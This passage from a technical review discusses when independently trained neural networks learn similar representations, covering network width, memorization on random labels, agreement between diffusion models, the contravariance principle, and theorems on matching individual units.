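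The last layer had 128 channels in the narrowest networks and 3,584 in the widest. CCA-type scores can rise by chance when layers have more dimensions, so comparing whole layers would have favoured the wide networks. Morcos and colleagues instead compared 128 channels drawn at random from the last layer of every network, which was the whole layer in the narrowest networks and less than 4% of it in the widest. They point out that this should, if anything, make the wide networks look less alike than they are. Chance inflation is therefore unlikely to explain their result.

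A year later, Kornblith and colleagues ran a similar experiment with linear CKA. They compared ten networks, each with eight convolutional layers of equal width, on the CIFAR-10 test images. CKA approached 1 as the width grew, and it did so at smaller widths for the early layers than for the later ones.

This experiment had no control like the 128-channel one, and uncorrected CKA drifts towards 1 in wide layers anyway. The order in which the layers levelled off could also be partly an artifact. If each channel at each image position counts as a dimension, the early layers have the most dimensions, because their grids are the finest, and therefore the most room for chance agreement. But chance probably doesn't account for most of the score at ordinary widths. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks with 96 to 192 channels per layer were much less similar to untrained ones than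 to each other.

The 2025 paper *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* varies the width of three fully connected layers from 16 to 256 units and compares networks at the layer that follows. That layer always has two units, so extra dimensions cannot inflate the scores. The toy task is to classify points in a plane by their angle. The researchers trained twenty seeds per width and kept the networks that classified more than 90% of the points correctly. As the width grew, the average dissimilarity between seeds and its spread both fell. The dissimilarity measure ignores rotations, so the finding concerns subspace agreement.

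The same paper illustrates how a very narrow layer can differ between runs. It describes an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with its final representation squeezed into two dimensions. The ten classes formed clusters, and some pairs, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run. But the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. These two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), yet their mean CCA was only 0.55. In a plane, a cluster has room for only a few neighbours, so each run ends up with one of many arrangements that work about equally well. A wider layer has room to keep more classes at suitable distances from each other, so the arrangement would depend less on the seed.

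### Width or accuracy

Wider networks also classified better in the experiment by Morcos and colleagues. Across their networks, the correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance was −0.96. They suggest that the distance, computed on training images, could predict test accuracy without held-out data. But a correlation this strong makes it hard to tell whether the networks became more alike because they were wider or because they were more accurate.

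Higher accuracy may itself make networks more similar. Two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images must both be right on at least 60% of them, while two that are each right on 96% must both be right on at least 92%. More accurate networks therefore have to agree more in their outputs, and this agreement could extend to the layers just before the output, where Morcos and colleagues measured similarity. Their experiment with random labels also shows that similarity can drop sharply at the same width when there is no rule to learn.

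Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same width and design at various learning rates. Many reached similar test accuracy, but their representations fell into five clusters that matched the learning rates. The 2025 sweep included only networks that passed 90% accuracy, which excludes poor performers but does not equalize accuracy above that mark. Narrow networks also failed to reach it more often. With six classes, 16 of the 20 networks of width 16 passed, compared with all 20 at width 256.

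A cleaner test would compare narrow and wide networks that have the same accuracy, for example by stopping the wide ones early. Stopping early would also shorten training, which the comparison would have to account for. The sweeps show that widening a network usually makes independently trained copies more similar, but not how much of this effect is due to better performance.

### Averages over many neurons

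There is also a theoretical reason to expect the effect. Take a layer with N neurons, and let h_i(x) be the weighted sum that neuron i receives for input x, before the activation function φ. The layer's kernel is

Φ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_i φ(h_i(x)) φ(h_i(x′))

A layer's kernel is the matrix XXᵀ used in linear CKA, before centering and divided by the number of neurons N. Each entry is an average over neurons of the product φ(h_i(x)) φ(h_i(x′)), where h_i(x) is the input to neuron i's activation function φ when the network is given x. Because the neurons are independent draws, if this product has standard deviation σ across neurons, the kernel entry has standard deviation σ/√N across seeds. Going from 100 to 10,000 neurons therefore makes the differences in kernel entries between seeds ten times smaller.

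CKA approaches 1 faster than that. Suppose each network's table is a shared table plus its own random error, and let e be the size of the error relative to the shared part. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the shared part, the CKA between two networks is 1/(1 + e²). Since e² shrinks in proportion to 1/N, a pair with a CKA of 0.90 at 100 neurons would have a CKA of about 0.999 at 10,000.

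Untrained layers also become more similar as they get wider. The true CKA between two random linear maps from the same 100 signals to N units is about N/(N + 100), so it rises from 0.50 at 100 units to 0.99 at 10,000. Wide layers can therefore have a high CKA just because each one averages over many random combinations of the same inputs.

Training complicates the argument because the neurons no longer develop independently. They all respond to the same prediction errors, and each layer feeds the next. One way around this is to study very wide networks under some parameterizations (rules for scaling the weights and learning rates with width) that let them fit their data while their hidden layers barely change. The averaging argument applies easily to these networks, but they learn essentially no features, and most people want to know about networks that do.

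Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, extend the argument to networks that do learn features. They use the mean-field parameterization, also called μP, in which features keep changing however wide the network is. In this setting the neurons of a layer affect each other only through a set of shared quantities, such as the kernels and the network's predictions. If q stands for these quantities over the whole course of training, their probability across random initializations is

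p(q) ∝ exp(N · S(q))

where S is a function that describes how the quantities interact. The factor N makes the peak of this distribution sharper as the network gets wider. Close to the peak q∞, S looks like an upside-down parabola, so p is nearly a normal distribution with covariance

−(1/N) [∇²S(q∞)]⁻¹

where ∇²S is the matrix of second derivatives. The variance falls as 1/N and the typical difference between seeds as 1/√N. In the infinite-width limit every run has the same kernels, and each neuron behaves like an independent draw from a single distribution that all runs share.

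The size of the differences also depends on depth and on how strongly the network learns features. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that feature learning can reduce the variance of the final predictions in two-layer networks. In deeper networks with strong feature learning, the variance of the kernels can accumulate substantially across layers. This could be one reason why later layers needed more channels than early ones in the CKA experiment by Kornblith and colleagues. Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory includes only the largest correction for finite width, and they note that smaller corrections seem to matter for realistic tasks and large training sets.

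The argument depends on how training works. Width alone would not be enough, because it gives a network more ways to represent things without changing what it computes. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show this for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. Replacing a neuron with two copies, each with half the original outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged but doubles the neuron's contribution to the table of similarities between inputs. One can also add neurons with any activity, as long as their outgoing weights are zero. By combining such changes, Theiss and colleagues construct networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated similarity tables.

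They also prove that, under certain conditions, picking the network with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity. Their results concern which networks exist, while the averaging argument concerns which ones training from random weights tends to find. Wide networks could in principle learn very different representations, because the task leaves them more freedom than narrow ones. If they usually don't, the reason must be the random initialization and the training process.

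### Why single neurons need not match

The averaging argument applies to kernels, which, like linear CKA, do not depend on which neuron computes which feature. Two very wide networks could therefore have nearly identical kernels, and so nearly perfect subspace agreement, even if a particular neuron in one had no exact counterpart in the other. Similarly, two large opinion poll samples from the same country give almost the same percentages, although hardly anyone is in both.

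The best matches between single neurons can still improve with width even if the neurons become no more standard, because a wider network has more candidates. Suppose that, regardless of width, the neurons' activity patterns point in random directions within a 20-dimensional space that both networks share. For a neuron in the first network, the best correlation with any neuron in the second is typically about 0.53 if the second network has 100 neurons, and about 0.74 if it has 10,000. These are true correlations, so using more test inputs would not remove them.

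In this example, the excess correlation would be about zero at either width. If the raw best correlation rises with width, that is therefore weak evidence that wide networks share individual neurons, unless the baseline from random mixtures rises less.

The theory also allows for shared neurons. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the directions of the axes can matter, and the distribution that neurons come from may be clustered. If it consisted of a few dozen clear types, such as detectors for edges at particular angles, any two wide networks would contain plenty of each type, and most neurons in one would have a close match in the other. The averaging argument predicts that wide networks have the same mix of neurons, but experiments are needed to determine whether that mix contains recognizable types.

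The 128-channel control of Morcos and colleagues also helps separate averaging within the last layer from other effects of width. It samples 128 random neurons whatever the layer's width, so wider layers provide no extra neurons to average over. Networks trained from different seeds still became more similar with width. This increase must have another source, perhaps the earlier layers, which kept all their neurons and passed on more consistent signals, or a change in what the last layer's neurons typically do.

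### Realistic widths

Infinite width is only useful as a guide if real networks come near it. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested this with image networks and transformers in the μP parameterization. For transformers they define width as the length of the vector that the layers pass along for each word or word piece, and the MLP layers inside are four times as wide. They trained the same design at many widths and looked for the width beyond which the training curves stopped changing:

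| Training data | Amount of training | Width at which loss curves come close to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet | four passes with heavily altered copies of the images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | one pass | about 4,000 |

All of these are widths that people use in practice. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had a width of 12,288.

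Besides the loss, predictions for individual test examples also moved towards those of the widest network, as did the kernels and the attention matrices, which record how strongly a transformer links the words of a text to each other. Vyas and colleagues also plotted the distribution of inputs to single neurons within a layer of the CIFAR-5m networks. The distribution began as a bell curve, and training changed its shape in almost the same way at every width, as one would expect if each network's neurons were a fresh sample from the same population.

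They used the widest network they had trained as a stand-in for the infinite-width limit, so most of their comparisons are between widths, and only some are directly between seeds. But if every wide network is close to the same limit, wide networks trained from different seeds must also be close to each other. They found that the variation in outputs between initializations was inversely proportional to width.

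The match with the infinite-width limit gets worse during training. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks matched the wide ones at first and then fell behind, while wider networks matched them for longer. Late in training, the gap between the loss and its limit shrank as a power of the width, but the exponent depended on the task and was far from the −1 that the theory predicts. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results hold for a fixed amount of training. Making a network wider while also training it for longer may not bring it any closer to the limit.

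Width had a less consistent effect when training data was repeated. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes over a random subset of 200,000 images, errors on the training images did not converge even at the largest widths, although errors on test images did. With 50,000 images, half of them wrongly labeled, results varied much more between initializations, and some groups of narrow networks did better than groups of wide ones.

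Narrow networks also differ from wide ones in a way that does not depend on the random seed. Vyas and colleagues found that combining the outputs of many narrow networks, which averages out the variation between seeds, still gave worse results than a single wide network. They call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width.

The 2019 experiment by Kornblith and colleagues also suggests that width changes both how much networks trained from different seeds vary and the typical arrangement of images they vary around. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. If narrow networks were just noisy versions of wide ones, they would be more similar to the widest network, because that comparison involves only one large error instead of two. Under the formula above, two narrow networks with a CKA of 0.90 to each other would each have a CKA of about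 0.95 to the limit. The typical narrow network must therefore arrange the images somewhat differently from a wide one.

### Wide networks on small datasets

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith report the clearest exception to the rule that wide networks learn similar representations. They trained ResNets, image networks with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. On CIFAR-10, they varied the depth from 14 to 164 layers and the width up to ten times the standard size, with ten seeds per design. They used a debiased version of CKA, so extra dimensions should not have inflated the similarity scores.

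Within a single small network, CKA was high for some pairs of layers and lower for others. In very wide or very deep networks, many consecutive layers had almost identical representations. Nguyen and colleagues call this a block structure, after the bright square it makes in a chart of all layer pairs. Whether the structure appears depends on the network's capacity relative to the size of its dataset. When they trained on fewer images, narrower networks developed blocks too.

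In a 38-layer network of standard width, which has no block, the layer similarities between two networks trained from different seeds looked much like those within one network. In the wide and deep networks, layers outside the block still showed some similarity across seeds, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. Greater width therefore does not guarantee more similar layers, and neither does better accuracy. The wider networks were more accurate. At 26 layers, for instance, test accuracy rose from 93.3% at standard width to 95.8% at ten times that width.

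Inside a block, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance and changes little from layer to layer. CKA weights directions by their variance, so the CKA between two such layers is close to the squared cosine of the angle between their first components. If those components differ from seed to seed, CKA is low regardless of what else the networks have in common.

Linear CKA can be low even when two layers share most of their directions. In an extreme case, each layer has eleven directions. One direction in each has 90% of the variance and is unrelated to anything in the other network. The other ten have 1% each and are identical in both. Linear CKA is then about 0.001, while mean CCA is 0.91. The low CKA in the blocks therefore shows that the dominant directions differ, but it barely measures how similar the rest of the representation is.

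Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant direction to a small group of images that produce very large activations. In one 164-layer network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another that differed only in its seed they had white ones. Plain blue images strongly activated the first network but not the second, and plain white images did the reverse. Excluding the 10% most dominant images from the comparison removed the block in all three runs examined, and in one run excluding 1% was enough. Each network had therefore picked up a real, simple property of the images, but which property it picked up depended on the seed.

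Changes in training can prevent these blocks from forming. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty that applied whenever the first component of a layer explained more than 20% of its variance. This removed the blocks without reducing accuracy. Randomly changing the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks, as did starting from a network already trained on other data. These methods generally made representations more similar across seeds, which is further evidence that similarity can change while width stays fixed and accuracy barely changes.

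The averaging theory and the blocks do not necessarily conflict. The theory is most accurate for networks that see each example about once, while these ResNets trained for 300 passes over a small dataset. Vyas and colleagues also found that repeating data disrupted the convergence in their experiments. Many of the networks with blocks were also very deep, and differences between seeds can build up with depth. Kornblith and colleagues saw CKA approach 1 in networks with only eight convolutional layers. Nguyen and colleagues studied image networks that were large for their datasets, and caution that language models, which train on far larger and more varied data, need separate investigation.

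## Generalization, memorization and the difficulty of the task

A network generalizes if it finds a rule that also works on new inputs, and it memorizes if it fits its training data without finding such a rule. In most width experiments, the wider networks also generalized better, so it is hard to separate the effect of width on similarity from the effect of generalization. Training on random labels can help separate them, because it removes the rule while keeping the architecture, width and images the same.

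### Networks trained on random labels

Morcos and colleagues trained two groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, all with the same design but different initial weights. One group learned the true labels. For the other group, they shuffled the labels once and gave all five networks the same shuffled labels, so a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck". Both groups reached almost zero training loss. The second group could do this only by memorizing the labels, because shuffled labels carry no information about new images.

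The researchers then measured the PWCCA distance between pairs of networks at each layer, using the training images. Each group of five networks has 10 pairs, and another 25 pairs combine one network from each group.

In the early layers, all three kinds of pair were equally similar. These layers probably detect simple features such as edges, which are useful whatever the labels are. In the later layers, networks trained on true labels were much closer to each other than networks trained on random labels were. But the distance between the true-label networks was still well above zero, so generalizing well did not lead them all to the same representation in these layers.

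Mixed pairs gave the more surprising result. In the later layers, two memorizing networks were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on the true labels, even though both had memorized the same 50,000 labels.

The output layer is different because training acts on it directly. Its last step, the softmax, turns a network's scores into probabilities for the ten classes. When the training loss is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the assigned label for almost every training image. Two networks trained to this point on the same labels, whether true or random, must therefore have nearly identical outputs on those images, and both groups did. On test images, only the networks trained on true labels still had similar outputs. Training had set no target for these images, and the memorizing networks had learned no general rule that applied to them, so their outputs depended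 on how each network happened to fit the training set.

Chance inflation is unlikely to explain the difference in the later layers. Both groups had the same widths, and memorizing networks probably use more directions, which would raise their chance scores. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the inner layers of a multilayer perceptron had low rank (they passed on few independent directions) when it was trained on true labels, and much higher rank when it was trained on random labels. A convolutional network and a recurrent network behaved similarly.

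The difference in rank may also explain the result. A network that learns real classes can discard most of what distinguishes one frog from another, so two such networks need to match in only a few important directions to be similar. A network trained on random labels has to keep many details that tell individual images apart, and many different combinations of details would work.

PWCCA showed the true-label networks becoming more similar again in their last two layers. Unweighted mean CCA showed the same broad contrast between the groups but did not show this rise, so the extra agreement seems to lie mostly in the directions that carry the most activity, which PWCCA weights more heavily. Morcos and colleagues measured agreement between subspaces and did not search for matching units, so it is unclear from their experiment whether memorizing networks also share fewer single neurons.

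### Predictions on unseen images

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, compared outputs within larger groups of networks throughout training. They trained 20 convolutional networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with true labels, 20 with one fixed set of random labels, and 20 on images made of random pixels. Within each group, only the initial weights differed.

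They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

p_m is the list of ten class probabilities that network m gives for an image, p̄ is the average of these lists over the M = 20 networks, and H is the entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. If all 20 networks are certain of the same class, both terms are 0. If they are all certain but split evenly over the ten classes, p̄ is uniform and the disagreement takes its maximum value.

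Networks trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more. Their test accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either set. The networks that memorized random labels could have agreed on test images too, if each had given a new image the label of the most similar training image and all had judged similarity in the same way.

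The disagreement may not have been total. Attri and Guth calculated how much 20 equally confident networks would disagree if each network's top class were random. Networks trained on random pixels came close to this value, but networks trained on real photographs with random labels stayed below it, perhaps because the structure of natural images gives their predictions some shared tendencies. The evidence is weak, though, because Attri and Guth offer the value only as a reference and also found that the label predicted for a test image was uniformly distributed across initializations, which suggests that the networks shared few such tendencies.

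Random labels were also harder to fit. Networks of many widths could fit the true labels, while random labels required wider networks as the training set grew. Based on a curve fitted to their training times, the networks in the main comparison would need about 35 passes over a very large dataset to reach 95% training accuracy with random labels, and about 10 with true labels. So a harder task can still produce less agreement between networks.

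### Diffusion models trained on separate images

A tougher test is to train two networks on entirely different examples of the same kind of thing. This is possible with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The network inside is a denoiser. Given a noisy image y, the best possible denoiser returns the average of all the clean images that could lie behind it, E[x|y]. From that average one can calculate the score,

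score(y) = (E[x|y] − y)/σ²

where σ is the noise level. The score indicates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and the scores at all noise levels together determine which images the model generates and how often.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of denoisers on photographs of faces. The two networks in a pair had no training image in common. The number of images per network ranged from 1 to 100,000. The researchers then generated images from both networks, starting from the same noise:

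| Training images per network | What the two networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | near copies of their own training images, so two different faces |
| 1,000 | faces similar to a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | nearly the same new face, unlike the training images of either network |

With 100,000 images, training and test errors were also equal at every noise level. Further experiments used photographs of bedrooms and a second network design.

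This agreement is impressive, but it can't show that generalization *causes* networks to agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalization as near-zero variation between models trained on different samples, so networks that generalize agree by definition. The definition is practical because it can be applied without knowing the true distribution of photographs, which nobody knows. However, two models could generalize perfectly in this sense and still make the same mistakes.

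The number of images needed for agreement varies. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), two diffusion models trained on separate sets of only 2,048 faces also generated nearly identical images until they began to memorize. Agreement can also depend on the noise level of the input. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), two models of another type converged to similar outputs when each had 10,000 to 100,000 training images, but their outputs diverged again on nearly noise-free inputs.

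Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* that diffusion models can agree very closely even when they memorize, provided that they memorize the same images. They trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 of various sizes and counted how often two models turned the same starting noise into images that a copy detector rated as near duplicates. Agreement was high for small training sets, where the models only reproduced training images, lower for medium-sized sets, and rose again for large ones, where the models produced new images.

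The agreement on small sets has an exact explanation. For training images y_1 to y_N, the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss is

D(x) = Σ_i y_i exp(−‖x − y_i‖²/2σ²) / Σ_i exp(−‖x − y_i‖²/2σ²)

This is a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy input x. The formula is for the simplest kind of diffusion process, which adds noise without rescaling the image. It gives one output for every x, including inputs not in the training set. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on small enough sets closely matched this solution, and therefore each other.

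### Generalization or constraint

A classifier trained on random labels and a diffusion model trained on a small dataset both memorize, but the diffusion model's loss constrains it more. The classifier's loss depends only on its outputs at 50,000 training points. The diffusion model's loss covers noisy versions of every training image at every noise level, and these extend over the whole input space.

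| Networks | Do they generalize? | What mainly determines the output on new inputs | Agreement there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, true labels | yes | the rule that links images to classes | high |
| Classifiers, same random labels | no | the initial weights | low |
| Diffusion models, same small image set | no | the formula for D(x) | high |
| Diffusion models, separate small sets | no | the same formula with different images | low |
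| Diffusion models, separate large sets | yes | what the two sets have in common, and the network design | high |

Whether outputs agree therefore depends on how tightly training constrains them on the inputs used for the comparison. Models that generalize are usually tightly constrained there, but the models that memorize the same small training set agree without generalizing.

Zhang and colleagues also found that two other kinds of image generator, GANs and VAEs, rarely turn the same noise into the same image. They take this as a sign that these models don't learn the distribution of images. A simpler explanation may be that the training objective doesn't determine which noise becomes which image. Rotating a GAN's random inputs changes which image each input produces but not how often each image appears, so the training objective has the same value either way.

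For the diffusion models with large training sets, the constraint must come partly from the network itself. The formula for D(x) holds for any number of images, so a network that minimized its training loss perfectly would memorize even 100,000 faces. Real networks don't reach this minimum, and the two networks in a pair fall short of it in the same way. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute this to the biases of the architecture and the training procedure. But if "constraint" includes everything that narrows down the result, it risks becoming another word for agreement. A constraint explains agreement only if we can specify it in advance, as we can with the formula.

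The diffusion comparisons concern images and denoised outputs, and a constraint on outputs need not reach the hidden layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, which compute

ŷ = W_2 W_1 x

Because W_2 can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units, the hidden activity can change almost arbitrarily while every output stays the same, on both old and new inputs. For a task that required placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues constructed an exact solution whose hidden activity, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. Therefore, neither low generalization error nor robustness to input noise determines the hidden layer.

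Robustness to noise in the *weights* does. So does choosing the solution with the smallest weights, which has the form

W_1 = R √S Vᵀ and W_2 = U √S Rᵀ

The training data determine U, S and V, but R is an arbitrary rotation. Any two such networks therefore have a CKA of 1, while the agreement between their individual units depends on chance. Simulations with nonlinear networks gave similar results for noise and error. The task's constraint on the output therefore explains agreement between hidden layers only when something also limits the weights, such as a tendency of training to keep them small.

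### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) proposes a general version of the constraint explanation, called the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer solutions a network of a given size can find, so any two solutions are more likely to be similar. Cao and Yamins introduced the principle to explain why artificial networks can resemble brains, but the same reasoning applies to two networks trained from different seeds.

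Fewer solutions are not necessarily more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) points out that a few very different solutions can be more diverse than many nearly identical ones. If an easy task had a thousand solutions that varied only slightly and a harder task had two with nothing in common, networks trained on the harder task would agree less. The principle also assumes a network of fixed size, so on its own it would not imply that wide networks agree more.

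In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and feed their own activity back in. In one task, the network had to remember the last signal on each of several channels, and the researchers made it harder by raising the number of channels from 3 to 32. They trained 50 networks per condition and stopped each one soon after it reached a fixed error level, which largely rules out differences in training error as an explanation.

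The study compared two networks by fitting a linear rule to each that predicted how its activity would change from one step to the next, then measuring how far apart the rules were after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics were more alike, but their weights were less alike, even after the units were reordered to give the best match.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, see this as support for the principle because many sets of weights can implement the same computation through reordering, rescaling and redundant units. Redundancy may be part of the explanation, but reordering can't be, because Huang and colleagues had already removed its effect. Rescaling is also doubtful because their networks used tanh activations, and with tanh, unlike ReLU, one can't rescale a unit and compensate afterwards. Huang and colleagues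 suggest that harder tasks may also move the weights further from their starting values, so that different networks' weights end up further apart.

The results for representations were less clear. Huang and colleagues also measured similarity with SVCCA, a version of mean CCA that first discards directions with little variance, and these scores did not follow the same pattern as the dynamics. Their experiment therefore supports contravariance for how activity unfolds over time, but not for subspace agreement as CCA measures it.

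### From linear agreement to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi replace the informal idea of a hard task with a number, and prove that under certain conditions subspace agreement implies unit agreement. For ReLU networks, the premises of their basic theorem are these:

1. Two networks, A and B, agree linearly at two adjacent layers. Let z_A(x) and z_B(x) be the weighted sums that the units of a layer receive for input x, before the activation function. One fixed linear map plus a constant shift must turn z_A(x) into z_B(x) exactly for every input considered, without merging different points. A second map must do the same at the next layer.
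2. The units that count are in use. The inputs must push a unit's weighted sum both above and below zero, and the unit must have at least one nonzero outgoing weight.
3. These units switch on and off at different boundaries. Units of one network whose boundaries coincide can be merged, and then count only once.
4. The inputs fill a region of the layer's space, including the neighbourhood of the boundaries. Isolated points would not be enough.
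5. Network A solves the task to a given accuracy, and no network of the same general design could do so with fewer than m units in use at this layer.

If A's layer has d units, then

share of A's units with an exact match in B ≥ m/d

The proof relies on the corner in the ReLU function. As a unit's weighted sum passes through zero, the activity of the next layer changes slope. An invertible linear map cannot create or remove this change, so the boundaries where the units' weighted sums are zero must lie in the same places in A and B. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so each shared boundary identifies a pair of matching units.

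The two-unit networks with signals f1 and f2 show what this rules out. Suppose the weighted sums are f1 and f2 in one network and (f1 + f2)/√2 and (f1 − f2)/√2 in the other. A rotation and a flip relate these two layers exactly. But after the ReLU, the first network changes slope where f1 or f2 is zero, and the second where f1 = −f2 or f1 = f2, so no linear map can make the next layers agree. The rotation R was free in Braun's linear networks because they have no changes in slope that would distinguish one rotation from another.

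Two units match here if one's weighted sum is an exact multiple of the other's. The multiple can be negative, in which case one unit is active when the other is silent. If the weighted sums are normally distributed, the activations after the ReLU then have a correlation of only about −0.47, so a researcher looking for high correlations between activations would miss the match.

Suppose that a task requires a layer to use at least m = 300 units. If the layer has 400 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 75% of them have a match. If it has 4,000, the guarantee falls to 7.5%. Both percentages are lower bounds that correspond to 300 units, so the smaller one does not mean that wide networks agree less. Under the premises, every unit in use with its own boundary has a match, so if the wide network uses 2,000 such units, at least half of its layer matches. The share of the wide layer that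 matches could be anywhere from 7.5% to 100%.

Nobody knows m for realistic tasks. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, partly because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the added units help. But units can help without being necessary, and m is the smallest number of units with which a network of that design could succeed, whether or not training would find that network. Morcos and colleagues mention that trained networks can sometimes lose as many as 90% of their parameters without much harm. Parameters are connections rather than whole units, but this suggests that networks use much that the task doesn't require. Yamins and Nayebi propose estimating m by pruning layers or retraining with narrower ones.

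Random labels require more width than true ones, so m is probably larger for them. But a high m/d means little if the networks do not agree linearly, and the memorizing networks of Morcos and colleagues disagreed in their later layers. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the units in those layers.

Agreement between real networks is never exact, and Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that allows for errors:

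share of approximate matches ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω_1 + ω_2)²/(κ²d)

ω_1 and ω_2 are the typical errors of the linear maps at the two layers, W is the matrix of B's weights between them, and κ is a constant that depends on the set of networks and on how close a match has to be. They do not calculate κ for any real network. Until someone does, the formula shows that small errors are tolerable, but not how small they must be.

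A further theorem addresses why adjacent layers should agree. If two networks agree linearly at a late layer, and the earlier layers contain no redundant units, the agreement passes backwards from layer to layer. The only exceptions are a set of weights that random weights would have zero probability of falling in. Networks trained on random labels don't contradict the theorem, even though their outputs are almost the same on training images while their late hidden layers differ. The training images are isolated points, and the outputs differ on test images, so these networks don't meet the theorem's premise.

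The networks trained on true labels are harder to explain. Their outputs were similar on test images as well, but their later layers still differed considerably. Either these layers contain redundant units, or small differences at the output can correspond to large differences in the layers before it. The second explanation is consistent with the version of the theorem that allows for errors, because an error can grow with each step back through the network.

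Yamins and Nayebi extend their results to the units inside a transformer's MLP layers, which can match individually. The results don't extend to the coordinates of the vectors that pass from block to block, because those vectors have no preferred axes.

### How training divides the work

The premises leave out redundant units, but training may produce them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on one or a few randomly chosen examples. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, analyse what it does in a network with more neurons than the task needs:

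f(x) = (1/√d) Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j · x)

d is again the width, w_j lists the incoming weights of neuron j, and a_j is its outgoing weight. The target is a linear function, y = β θ · x, where θ is a fixed direction and β sets the size. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, two neurons can represent it exactly, one pointing along θ and the other along −θ.

With exactly two neurons, this is the only perfect solution, apart from swapping the neurons or rescaling their weights. With four or more, the task does not determine the hidden layer, because there are infinitely many other perfect solutions in which pairs of neurons point in other directions and their unwanted contributions cancel. SGD would never leave such a solution, since its error is zero on every example.

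Training largely does. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that if the initial weights are small enough, SGD turns *every* neuron towards θ or −θ, depending on the sign of its outgoing weight, and only then fits the target. Let A_j be the size of the outgoing weight and B_j the part of w_j that points in the neuron's eventual direction. While the network's output is still tiny, one step changes them by roughly

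A_j → A_j + (τ/2) B_j and B_j → B_j + (τ/2) A_j

where τ is proportional to the learning rate. Each makes the other grow, so their average, G_j = (A_j + B_j)/2, increases exponentially. The part of w_j at right angles to θ hardly changes and soon becomes negligible.

All the neurons grow at about the same rate, so small differences at the start persist. Among neurons with the same sign, the share of the function that neuron j ends up carrying is approximately

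share_j = G_j² / Σ_i G_i²

with G measured at initialization. A neuron that starts with a G 20% above another's ends up with a 44% larger share. In 60 training runs with 4, 16 or 64 neurons, the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares had a correlation of at least 0.948 at every width.

The contravariance bound guarantees almost nothing in this case. A linear target has no changes of slope, so by Yamins and Nayebi's count the task arguably doesn't force the layer to use any units. Even if one counts the two neurons that an exact solution needs, the guarantee for a layer of 1,000 is only 0.2%. But in a run with 1,000 neurons, all ended up within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of θ or −θ, so almost every neuron would have a near-perfect counterpart in a second network trained this way. The bound is far too low here because the agreement comes from the training method rather than the task.

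The premise that units have different boundaries also fails, because all the neurons end up switching on and off at nearly the same boundary. The theorem merges such neurons, which removes the differences in how much each one contributes, and the initialization determines those differences. Yamins and Nayebi call the effect of learning on their conditions an open question, and see no immediate reason why training should favour the exceptional weights for which agreement fails to pass backwards. In this example, training favours another special arrangement, a layer full of near duplicates, which violates their requirement that layers contain no redundant units.

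Most similarity scores would hardly change when two networks divide the work differently among their neurons. The total contributions of the neurons along θ and along −θ are the same for every seed, so linear CKA between two such networks is close to 1, and so is each neuron's correlation with its best match in the other network. One-to-one matching can give a lower score. If 600 of 1,000 neurons point along θ in one network and 400 in the other, 200 neurons have to be paired with neurons that point the opposite way, and the average correlation drops to about 0.71. Removing a single neuron could also do much more damage in one network than removing its counterpart would in the other.

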